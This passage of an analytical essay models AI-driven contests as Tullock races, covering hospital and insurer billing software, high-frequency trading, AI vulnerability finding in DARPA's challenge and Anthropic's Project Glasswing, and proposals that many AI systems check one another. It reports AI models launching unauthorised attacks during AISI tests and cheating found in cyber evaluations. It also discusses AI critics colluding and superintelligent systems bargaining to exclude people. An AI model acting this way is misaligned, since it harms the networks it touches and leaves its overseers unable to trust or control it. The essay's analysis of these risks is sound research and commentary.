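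One Blue Cross insurer audited a hospital system where the code rose from 2.9% of maternity admissions to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, up to 4.7% of admissions had a valid diagnosis, compared with the 2.9% coded two years earlier. So the hospital system could have missed real cases before and added many more false ones later. But this is a single outlier, and the insurer chose both the hospital system and the auditor.

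A second BCBSA study, in September, estimated that more intensive coding of hospital stays added $942 million in costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55%. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* adds that the $653 million came from more than 55,000 extra complex cases, at about $11,800 each. At the hospitals whose coding grew fastest, intensive-care use, transfusions, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower. This addresses one weakness of the childbirth data, where a woman could be anaemic without needing a transfusion. If these patients were sicker as a group, they should have needed more treatment or longer stays.

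### What hospitals reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which lobbies for hospitals, calls the accusations unsubstantiated. AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the population is ageing, simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and people still check the codes AI proposes. It cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But the index is calculated from the categories that hospitals bill, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

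AHA makes a stronger case about the insurers' own coding. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run plans for Medicare, the government pays an insurer more if its members are sicker. AHA cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's official advisers that upcoding (recording patients as sicker than they are) contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. Insurers therefore have a reason to find more illness when they are collecting money and less when they are paying it out. This shows that both sides respond to the same incentive, but not that hospitals code accurately.

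Software vendors give a third account, saying that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). *Payer study* (2026), from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, quotes an expert on the hospitals' side who also attributes the increase to better documentation.

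PHTI, which has less at stake than any of these, concludes that AI is making billing more intensive and that this raises spending even if every new code is correct. In October, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reported PHTI's finding that one health system gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month. That is about $12,000 a year, close to the $13,000 per clinician that one scribe vendor advertises. PHTI puts the time saved at only about two hours per physician a year.

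### Spending on AI, denials and appeals

Each side describes its AI as a response to the other's, which is escalation if both descriptions are accurate. HCA Healthcare, the largest listed US hospital chain, has said its tools are a response to "growing denial and underpayment activities", according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA. The insurer Centene complained that in some places everyone who arrives at an emergency department with a fever suddenly has sepsis, a life-threatening condition.

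It's unclear whether hospitals or insurers are spending more on AI. Menlo Ventures surveyed 700 executives and estimated that spending on healthcare AI reached $1.4 billion in 2025, nearly triple the year before, with about $1 billion from health systems and only about $50 million from insurers. Menlo invests in AI and healthcare technology, so it benefits if the market looks large and fast-growing. UnitedHealth alone hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, about thirty times what Menlo reported for all insurers a year earlier. The two figures almost certainly count different things, and much of UnitedHealth's AI has nothing to do with disputed bills. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital revenue cycle teams evolve as AI ‘arms race’ heats up* quotes a finance executive at an Illinois hospital group who thinks insurers are "definitely ahead", but he has an interest too.

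PHTI reports that insurers initially deny about one in ten prior authorisation requests. In Medicare Advantage, hospitals and patients appeal 12% of denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed. So out of 100 denials, about 10 are reversed and 88 go unchallenged. We can't assume that 82% of those 88 would also be reversed, because people presumably appeal their best cases. But an insurer that knows most denials will stand has less reason to deny carefully, and software that makes appeals nearly effortless would change that.

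Each round of a prior authorisation costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. AHA's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) cites an estimate by Premier, a company that works for hospitals, that providers spent $25.7 billion on getting claims settled in 2023. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

Insurers and vendors report that AI speeds up individual steps, but PHTI has not yet found evidence that it lowers the average cost per claim once the price of the software is included. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026), an interview with PHTI's director, leaves open whether the technology will reduce national spending or just speed up "the fight over the dollar". A simple model of contests shows how AI could speed up the fight without reducing spending, even if the software does everything its buyers hope for.

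### A contest over $1,000

The model is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose a hospital and an insurer disagree over $1,000. The hospital makes $x$ filings and the insurer makes $y$, where a filing is any piece of work that pushes the decision its way, such as a letter, a record or an audit. In a Tullock contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The hospital's chance is

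$$p = \frac{x}{x+y}.$$

A filing costs the hospital $c_H$ and the insurer $c_I$. The hospital chooses $x$ to make $1000p - c_H x$ as large as possible, and the insurer chooses $y$ to make its total bill, $1000p + c_I y$, as small as possible. Each keeps filing until one more filing would cost as much as it gains, which gives

$$\frac{1000\,y}{(x+y)^2} = c_H, \qquad \frac{1000\,x}{(x+y)^2} = c_I.$$

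Multiply the first equation by $x$ and the second by $y$, and the left-hand sides become identical. So $c_H x = c_I y$, which means that the two sides spend the same amount even if their costs differ. Solving for the rest,

$$p = \frac{c_I}{c_H + c_I}, \qquad \text{spending by each side} = 1000\,p(1-p).$$

| Cost of a filing | Hospital's filings | Insurer's filings | Each side spends | Hospital wins |
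|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 for both | 10 | 10 | $250 | 50% |
| $12.50 for both | 20 | 20 | $250 | 50% |
| $12.50 for the hospital, $25 for the insurer | 17.8 | 8.9 | $222 | 67% |

With equal costs, the hospital and the insurer each spend $250 contesting the $1,000, and on average the hospital collects $500 from the insurer. If they had split the $1,000 evenly without a contest, each would be $250 better off. Together they spend 50% of the disputed amount fighting over it, a share economists call dissipation.

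Halving the cost per filing for both sides changes none of this. Each side files twice as much, and the extra filings cancel out, like the heating and cooling in the room that stayed at 22 degrees. The cost per filing would show a 50% efficiency gain, even though neither side spends less in total.

If only the hospital's costs fall, the hospital gains. It wins two-thirds of the time, and its average net income from the dispute rises from $250 to $444. The insurer's total cost rises from $750 to $889. The insurer then has a reason to buy the same software, which would bring its cost back down to $750, saving $139. The calculation is symmetrical, so each side will buy the software at any price below $139 per dispute, whatever the other does. If the software costs $50 per dispute, both buy it and each ends up $50 worse off than when neither had it.

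This pattern matches PHTI's conclusion that AI may cut an organisation's own prior authorisation costs but hasn't cut costs across the health system. It doesn't prove the model, because tools that are new, expensive and badly integrated would also produce it for a while.

### How much a small advantage matters

In the basic contest, a side that files 10% more than its rival wins about 52% of the time. Other contests reward a small lead much more. A more general formula is

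$$p = \frac{x^r}{x^r + y^r},$$

where $r$ measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. If costs are equal and $r$ is no more than 2, each side spends $r/4$ of the prize.

| Decisiveness $r$ | Chance of winning with 10% more effort | Each side spends on $1,000 | Dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | $125 | 25% |
| 1 | 52% | $250 | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | $500 | 100% |

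Above 2, there is no longer an equilibrium in which each side picks one level of effort. The sides have to vary their effort unpredictably, and on average they still spend the whole $1,000.

Unequal rivals waste less than equal ones, and the difference grows as the side making more effort becomes more certain to win. In the extreme case, that side always wins, and two equal sides together spend $1,000 on average. If the same effort costs one side half as much as the other, the weaker side often makes no effort, average total spending drops to $500, and the stronger side wins three-quarters of the time.

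Who judges the dispute and how they judge it therefore matter more than how easy filings are to produce. When an insurer's program accepts or rejects claims based on how complete the paperwork is, a small advantage in paperwork decides the outcome. Neither side gains much from writing more letters if a reviewer reads the patient's record once and ignores any that come later.

### Where real bills depart from the model

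The basic contest does not account for whether a bill is correct, so a false claim backed by ten filings does as well as a true claim backed by ten. If the evidence in the record makes each filing by the side in the right count as much as nine by the other, then with equal costs and $r = 1$, the side in the right wins 90% of the time and each side spends $90. Good evidence makes the right outcome more likely and cuts total spending from $500 to $180, because the side likely to lose has less reason to spend.

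Some of the effort classed as waste in the model is therefore useful. Somebody has to write and check the notes, and accurate records help the next doctor as well as the billing office, although a scribe that improves the record can also inflate the bill.

The model treats the $1,000 in dispute as fixed, but coding software can create new disputes by finding more billable conditions. PHTI reports that some insurers respond with across-the-board downcoding, and AHA complains that they often do this without reading the medical record. Suppose some hospitals' bills are 10% too high, and the insurer cuts every payment by 10%. A hospital that pads a $100 bill to $110 gets $99, while an honest one gets $90. The cut penalizes accurate billing and gives the honest hospital a reason to buy coding software. The principals of the two regression agents faced the same temptation to exaggerate.

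The result that cheaper filings leave spending unchanged applies only if both sides were already filing as much as they wanted. Suppose the hospital's billing office has time for only two filings at $25 each. The insurer's best reply is to make about seven, costing $174, and the hospital wins only 22% of the time. If software removes the limit on the hospital's time, both sides spend the full $250. The hospital's chance of winning rises to 50%, but total spending more than doubles, from $224 to $500. The 12% appeal rate suggests that many hospitals and patients were filing less than they wanted.

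The model probably overstates what each side spends on a single dispute. For an upgrade worth $11,800, it predicts that each side will spend $2,950. Ten rounds of prior authorisation, at PHTI's prices, would cost the two sides a combined $600 to $800. Billing disputes may cost more than authorisation disputes, but a gap this large suggests that staff time is limited, or that extra paperwork affects the outcome much less than the basic formula assumes.

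### Trading programs racing for the same quote

Nobody has measured dissipation in American hospital billing, but economists have come closer to measuring it in stock trading. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and then prices in Chicago jump, making the share worth £10.01. The firm's program tries to cancel the offer, while other firms' programs try to buy the share before it does. All the programs receive the news. The exchange handles their messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the first to arrive determines whether the offer is cancelled or the share is sold for £10.00.

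Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) traced the prize to this rule. Even if every firm reacts at the same instant with the same equipment, one message has to be first, so each firm has a reason to pay for a slightly faster connection. They estimated that one such trade, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and funds that track it, was worth about $75 million a year. The total was harder to estimate because ordinary market data don't include the failed attempts of firms that lost the race.

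Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) solved this in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* by using the messages themselves. Two of them worked at the British financial regulator, which can legally demand such data. They obtained all the messages that trading firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large British companies over nine weeks in 2015. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* puts the total at 2.2 billion. A failed attempt to buy or cancel that arrives just after a successful one shows that there was a race.

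| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each of the 100 largest companies' shares | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in races (100 largest companies) | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Race profits relative to all trading | 42p per £10,000 |

At £2 a race, the prizes total just over £1,000 a day in the shares of each of the largest companies. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide. Other investors pay for it, because a firm that expects to lose some of these races has to offer slightly worse prices to everybody. The researchers estimate that this cost of trading would be 17% lower without the races.

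The $5 billion is what firms stand to win, not what they spend on microwave links, undersea cables and rooftops next to exchanges. Evenly matched rivals would spend all of it in a contest this decisive. But six firms win 82% of the races, so some of them probably have an advantage and keep part of the money as profit. The figure is also extrapolated from one exchange in 2015. It still shows how races worth £2 each can become expensive when programs repeat them every minute in every share.

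The race also shows that when everyone's technology improves, the margins shrink but each race still has only one winner. In about a decade, the margins that matter went from thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths.

### Taking away the prize for effort

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing the rule instead of the technology. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them at a single price. If the interval is a tenth of a second, a lead of 10 microseconds matters only when the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds, or about once in 10,000 times. In every other case, the rivals' orders are in the same batch as the firm's cancellation. If the firm hasn't cancelled in time, the buyers have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards £10.01 and leaves almost nothing for the fastest. Trading algorithms can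 otherwise work as before.

The closest equivalent to a batch auction in billing would be to stop paying more for secondary diagnoses. Suppose half of all stays are complex and a complex stay earns an extra $11,800. The insurer could instead pay $5,900 more for every stay. Total payments would be the same, and finding one more diagnosis would earn nothing. But a hospital where 60% of stays are complex would receive $1,180 less per stay on average, and every hospital would have a reason to turn the sickest patients away. This problem arises because a diagnosis is evidence of what a patient's care should cost. Batch auctions avoid it because the order in which messages arrive within a few microseconds carries no information about what a share is worth.

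A less drastic change would keep the tiers but make diagnoses harder to dispute. Wennberg and colleagues want payments to depend on objective clinical signs and on treatment. Laboratory results would have the same effect as good evidence in the model, making the side that is right more likely to win and the dispute less worth fighting. Tying payment to treatment is riskier, because if a hospital can bill for anaemia only when it gives a transfusion, some patients may get transfusions they don't need.

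Insurers can also publish their rules, so that fewer disputes begin. From January 2027, a federal rule requires Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan to let doctors' software look up what needs authorisation and which documents to send. With other tools that PHTI describes, a doctor who requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy might learn during the visit that the insurer will approve 12 immediately. The organisations involved in one pilot reported 88% fewer appeals, but they measured the result themselves. PHTI's participants expect such changes to help mainly with simple cases and missing paperwork, because insurers disagree about what is medically necessary. Four large insurers together require authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those.

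When an insurer drops a prior-authorisation requirement, the contest over it ends. AJMC (2026) cites a count by BCBSA and another insurers' association that participating plans have eliminated 11% of their requirements, or 6.5 million requests. At a combined $60 to $80 a round for both sides, that would save $390 million to $520 million even if each request had taken only one round. Prior authorisation also prevents some treatment, which reduces medical and drug spending by up to 5% according to estimates that PHTI cites, so insurers will presumably drop the requirements that save them least.

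PHTI's participants also suggested letting providers skip the review in return for a lower payment. In the $1,000 dispute, fighting leaves the hospital with $250 on average and costs the insurer $750, so both would prefer any certain payment between those amounts. But if that payment were $600, a hospital could add a false claim and collect the money for nothing. If the insurer audited 5% of claims and caught every false one among them, it would need a penalty of more than $11,400 per false claim caught to make false claims unprofitable on average. An independent party would have to decide which claims were false, and contests between AI systems don't always have one.

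## AI attackers and defenders in software security

No third party judges the contest between people who attack computer systems and people who defend them. Both sides now use language models to search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what the owner wants to prevent, such as reading private files. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it unless a defender has found and fixed it first. In the billing contest, cheaper filings on both sides cancelled out. The gains from language models need not cancel out here, because once a defender has fixed a flaw, no attacker can use it.

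A defender has to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and can choose where to look for it. One successful method may also work against thousands of organisations that run the same program. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that this has given attackers the advantage for decades, and recommends defences that protect many organisations at once.

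Software makers have some of these defences already. They can read their own source code, which attackers often can't, and search it for flaws before release. A single fix can protect every user who installs it, though some take more than a year to do so.

### How many flaws the attacker is left with

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender independently find a share $s$ of them each, and the defender fixes everything it finds before the attacker can strike. The defender has missed a share $1-s$ of the attacker's finds, so the attacker is left with

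$$100 \times s \times (1-s)$$

usable flaws. That is 9 if each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25 if each finds half, and 9 again if each finds nine-tenths. Better tools on both sides help the attacker at first, because two searchers who each find little rarely find the same things. Once both find more than half, further improvement helps the defender, who has by then found most of what the attacker can find.

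Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, derived this pattern from a more general formula. If there are $N$ flaws, and the attacker and defender spend efforts $A$ and $D$, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to have

$$\min\{N,A\} \cdot \frac{N-\min\{N,D\}}{N}$$

usable flaws. With equal efforts this is the same as the expression above. They found a similar pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one covers the whole border.

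The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover everything, which is probably impossible in missile defence. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor that works half the time, about 5 out of 10 missiles get through, and about 50 out of 100. Growth on both sides then favours the attacker at every scale. In software, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defender to win in the long run only if it can find a large majority of the flaws, and do so faster than programmers add new ones.

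Counting flaws can also make a defence look better than it is. If both sides independently find 90% of 100 flaws, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one that the defender missed. At 99% the chance is still 63%, and it falls below 10% only when both find about 99.9%. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* makes a similar point, that attackers need only one successful path while defenders must account for all of them.

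A path usually has several steps, though, and the attacker has to complete each one. Suppose an attacker must get through three layers of protection with ten flaws in each, and both sides find 99% of them. The chance that any one layer has a usable flaw is about 9%, but the chance that all three do is less than 0.1% if the layers are independent. So a defender can gain a lot from adding layers even if it never finds every flaw.

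### When both sides find the same flaws

Attackers and defenders with similar tools may find the same flaws more often than chance would predict. If each side finds a share $s$ of 100 flaws, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their finds, from 0 for independent searches to 1 for identical ones, the attacker has $100\,s(1-s)(1-\rho)$ flaws that the defender missed. At $s = 0.5$, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 reduces that number from 25 to 12.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human experts do, which would favour the defender.

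Attackers and defenders used to find few of the same flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an estimate, from before language models, that the overlap was 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. If those are shares of the attackers' finds, defenders had found less than a tenth of the flaws attackers knew about, and better tools on both sides would at first have helped attackers. But the same research, described in HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, concluded that encouraging better search tools was an efficient way for defenders to reduce attackers' stock of unknown flaws. The two conclusions are compatible if defenders get the better tools first.

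Anthropic has since compared two groups of its Mythos Preview agents. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, while a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. This group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. The second group worked independently, in places the researchers had assigned, and found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

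The coordinated agents used four times as many tokens as the independent agents, which had to look for flaws in the core code. About half of the flaws the coordinated agents found were outside that code, so the results don't show that coordination makes agents twelve times better. Anthropic says the two methods needed a comparable number of tokens per flaw within the core code.

The 12 flaws that both groups found would have hindered the small group as an attacker far more than the large group. With the large group defending, the small group would have been left with 9 of its 21 flaws, whereas the large group would have kept 254 of its 266 if the roles had been reversed.

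The large group found 57% of the small group's flaws. This could mean that it had found more than half of all the flaws in the core code, or only that copies of one model notice the same kinds of mistake. An attacker using another company's model might find fewer of the same flaws. The large group was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that it was not close to finding them all.

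### When fixes arrive late

In the simple model, a flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker, but this holds only if the defender fixes it in time. If the defender fixes a share $f$ of the flaws it finds before the attacker strikes, the attacker is left with $100\,s(1-fs)$ flaws.

| Share of its finds that the defender fixes in time | Both find 10% | Both find 50% | Both find 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
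| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 47.5 | 81.9 |

The attacker's total now peaks at $s = 1/(2f)$. If the defender fixes half or less of what it finds, the peak is at $s = 100\%$ or higher, so improving both sides' tools always helps the attacker. Overlap between the two sides' finds then matters little. With 10% of finds fixed and $s = 0.5$, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the attacker's total only from 47.5 to about 46.

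Somebody has to confirm a reported flaw, write a fix and release it, and then every user has to install it. An official of ARPA-H, an American health research agency, said that patching a vulnerability takes 491 days on average in healthcare and 60 to 90 days in other sectors (Infosecurity Magazine, *#DEFCON*).

If attackers get faster, organisations that patch quickly see the largest proportional increase in exposure. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a publicly disclosed flaw into a working attack, and AI reduces this to one day. An organisation that patches in 60 days is then exposed for 59 days instead of 30, almost twice as long. A hospital that takes 491 days is exposed for 490 days instead of 461, an increase of only about 6%, though it is still in far more danger than the faster organisation.

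### A competition in automatic defence

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see how much of the defender's work software could do alone. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs.

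In the final, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. The average patch took 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including one that only demonstrates a flaw, so this is not the average cost of a repair. It puts total spending at $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that teams patched, although seven teams were often working on the same flaws.

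Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had competed, reported that fuzzing, a standard technique that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63 flaws in laboratory conditions. Two of the three highest-placed systems stopped working partway through the final, so the scores partly measured reliability. Language models did seem to help, since the teams found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

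The patches were less dependable. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple repair agents proof of each flaw and reviewed by hand the patches that passed every automatic check. They judged 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and a few added new bugs. Patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100% among the five finalists for which they discuss it. This gives attackers another advantage, because they find out at once whether an attack works, while a defender's patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

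The finalists did not face opponents, unlike the programs in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. Those programs attacked each other as well as defending themselves. The newer competition therefore shows how well AI can find and repair flaws when nobody is trying to exploit them first.

### Project Glasswing and its backlog

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving Apple, Google, Microsoft and other selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity.

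Companies that fixed their own code moved quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Open-source projects were slower to patch flaws because they often depend on volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Some of the projects' maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that presumably covers only the flaws already patched, so the eventual average will be higher.

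Anthropic publishes a count of its open-source vulnerability reports at all severity levels. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

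The share of flaws patched doubled in just over five months, but the backlog tripled. The 12% patched in Glasswing's open-source work is far below the half that the defender needs in the model. The comparison is rough, because maintainers will fix more of these flaws later, and most of the unpatched ones are secret, so an attacker would have to find them too. But "patched" means only that maintainers have released a fix, which users may not have installed.

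The counts are uncertain. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November total leaves out many duplicate reports. A further queue of 37,966 candidate flaws has formed before the reporting stage. Outside firms have reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those reviewed.

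In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), who works for a company that sells vulnerability information, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard showed 421. Somebody had also patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that different searchers find the same flaws and that leaving a known one in a queue is therefore riskier.

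The security writer Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he says there is "something fishy about the data" and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so readers can later check that it hasn't changed the details, but the fingerprints don't let anybody check today whether the unpublished findings are real.

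### Tests of automatic attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview self-contained hacking puzzles, and the model solved 73% of those at expert level. A year earlier, no model could solve any at that level. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average.

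An attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 30% of the time, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

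Neither the American competition, which tested defence without attackers, nor the British evaluation, which tested attack without defenders, measured the balance between attack and defence. The British scores may also be somewhat inflated, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

It is clearer that AI systems are improving at cyber tasks than whether attackers or defenders benefit more. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the revised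 trend predicted.

### Who gains during the transition and afterwards

Anthropic expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers will catch flaws before they release software, but it sees new risks in the period when people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Garfinkel and Dafoe's forecast is similar, except that in their model the attacker's early advantage comes from the two sides finding different flaws, not from slow patching. This difference matters for policy because better search tools would eventually remove the advantage in their model, but make the slow-patching problem worse unless maintainers can also write and release fixes faster.

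Aspen Digital looked for falls in threats, vulnerabilities and their consequences across the whole internet, and suggests that defenders "may finally be gaining momentum", especially in software security. Its research covers defence overall and doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

The case for pessimism is that some organisations are slow to adopt new defences, a problem that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)* examines. A large software company may search its code as thoroughly as any attacker, while a small clinic has a custom-built system that nobody has ever searched for flaws. If attackers can find 90 of the 100 flaws in the clinic's system, they can use all 90. The transition could therefore be over for the software company when it is only beginning for the clinic.

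It is also unclear whether the supply of flaws runs out. Tseng and colleagues found that Go programs trained against known attacks still lost many games to new attackers. In software, programmers also keep adding code. Software makers have one advantage, since they can search each new version for flaws before anyone else sees it. If a release adds 20 flaws and its makers find 90% of them first, attackers have only two left to look for.

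### What restricted access does to the balance

If the strongest AI systems are kept away from attackers, the model's assumption that both sides find the same share of flaws no longer holds. Suppose defenders can find 90% of the flaws with a new AI system, while attackers without it can find 30%, and the attackers later catch up. The table shows how many of 100 flaws the attackers can use.

| | Defenders have fixed 10% of their finds | Defenders have fixed 90% of their finds |
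|---|---|---|
| Attackers find 30% | 27 | 6 |
| Attackers find 90% | 82 | 17 |

Restricted access keeps attackers in the first row for a while, with 27 usable flaws. When they catch up, they will have 17 if defenders have used that time to fix the flaws they found, and 82 if defenders have not.

The head start may be short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Both models date from April 2026. Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and if he is right, restricting it achieved little except publicity.

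Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to restrict. Their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use, and users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, and in a later test the Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

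Four to seven months is long enough for an organisation that patches in 60 to 90 days, provided the maintainers have written the fix by then, but too short for a hospital that takes 491 days.

Restricting access to the model also shuts out most defenders. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Everyone who runs the partners' software benefits from their fixes, but an organisation outside the project can't use the model to search code that no one else uses. Widening access would help such organisations but make it more likely that an attacker gains access too.

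Choosing trustworthy organisations doesn't guarantee that their agents will only defend. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Mythos 5 had already attacked a real software project during one of AISI's tests. A defender who gives such a model access to its network therefore needs to monitor the model as well as the attackers.

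## The proposal that many AI systems would check one another

People can't review everything an AI agent does on a network, so another AI system will usually monitor it. Some researchers would extend this arrangement to society as a whole. They argue that if many advanced AI systems pursue different goals, each will have a reason to oppose any system that tries to take over, much as separate branches of government restrain each other.

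The proposal works only if the systems restrain one another and the resulting balance leaves people with something worth having. Its proponents tend to focus on whether the systems would restrain one another.

### The case for mutual restraint

Much of the case for this proposal comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he urged forecasters to start from the AI systems that developers had built, which were numerous and varied, instead of imagining a single mind. He later proposed "open agencies", in which systems with different roles work on a task under human guidance. For example, one system might draft designs for a bridge while others look for weaknesses and people choose among the designs.

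This check fails if the critics secretly side with the designer. Drexler thinks people can readily prevent such collusion, even among superintelligent systems (those far more capable than any person), and stresses that the argument assumes no limit on intelligence. Collusion gets harder as more systems have to take part, as they differ more in training and knowledge, and as they have fewer chances to communicate or remember past favours.

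Suppose ten critics examine a design with a dangerous flaw, and each has an 80% chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is about 11%. If they are copies that all make the same choice, the chance is still 80%. The protection comes from the differences between the critics, so adding more copies of one model doesn't help.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has made a related argument that the answer to a dangerous AI system is better AI systems working for the other side. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that developers speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. Favouring defence could work well in software, where fixes last, but other attacks may be harder to stop. However good its AI is, a defender that identifies an engineered virus within hours still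 needs months to vaccinate everyone.

### A bargain without people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with current methods would lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a variety of such systems to help, because he thinks they would make deals with one another and leave people out.

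Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal version of such a deal. The systems read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it could expect to win, and adopt a shared goal that reflects the agreement. For example, two equally powerful systems with different goals might build a successor that gives half the available resources to each goal. People can't join because they can't verify a superintelligent system's code or open their own minds to inspection. Soares adds in a 2022 essay on decision theory that people would have little to offer in return.

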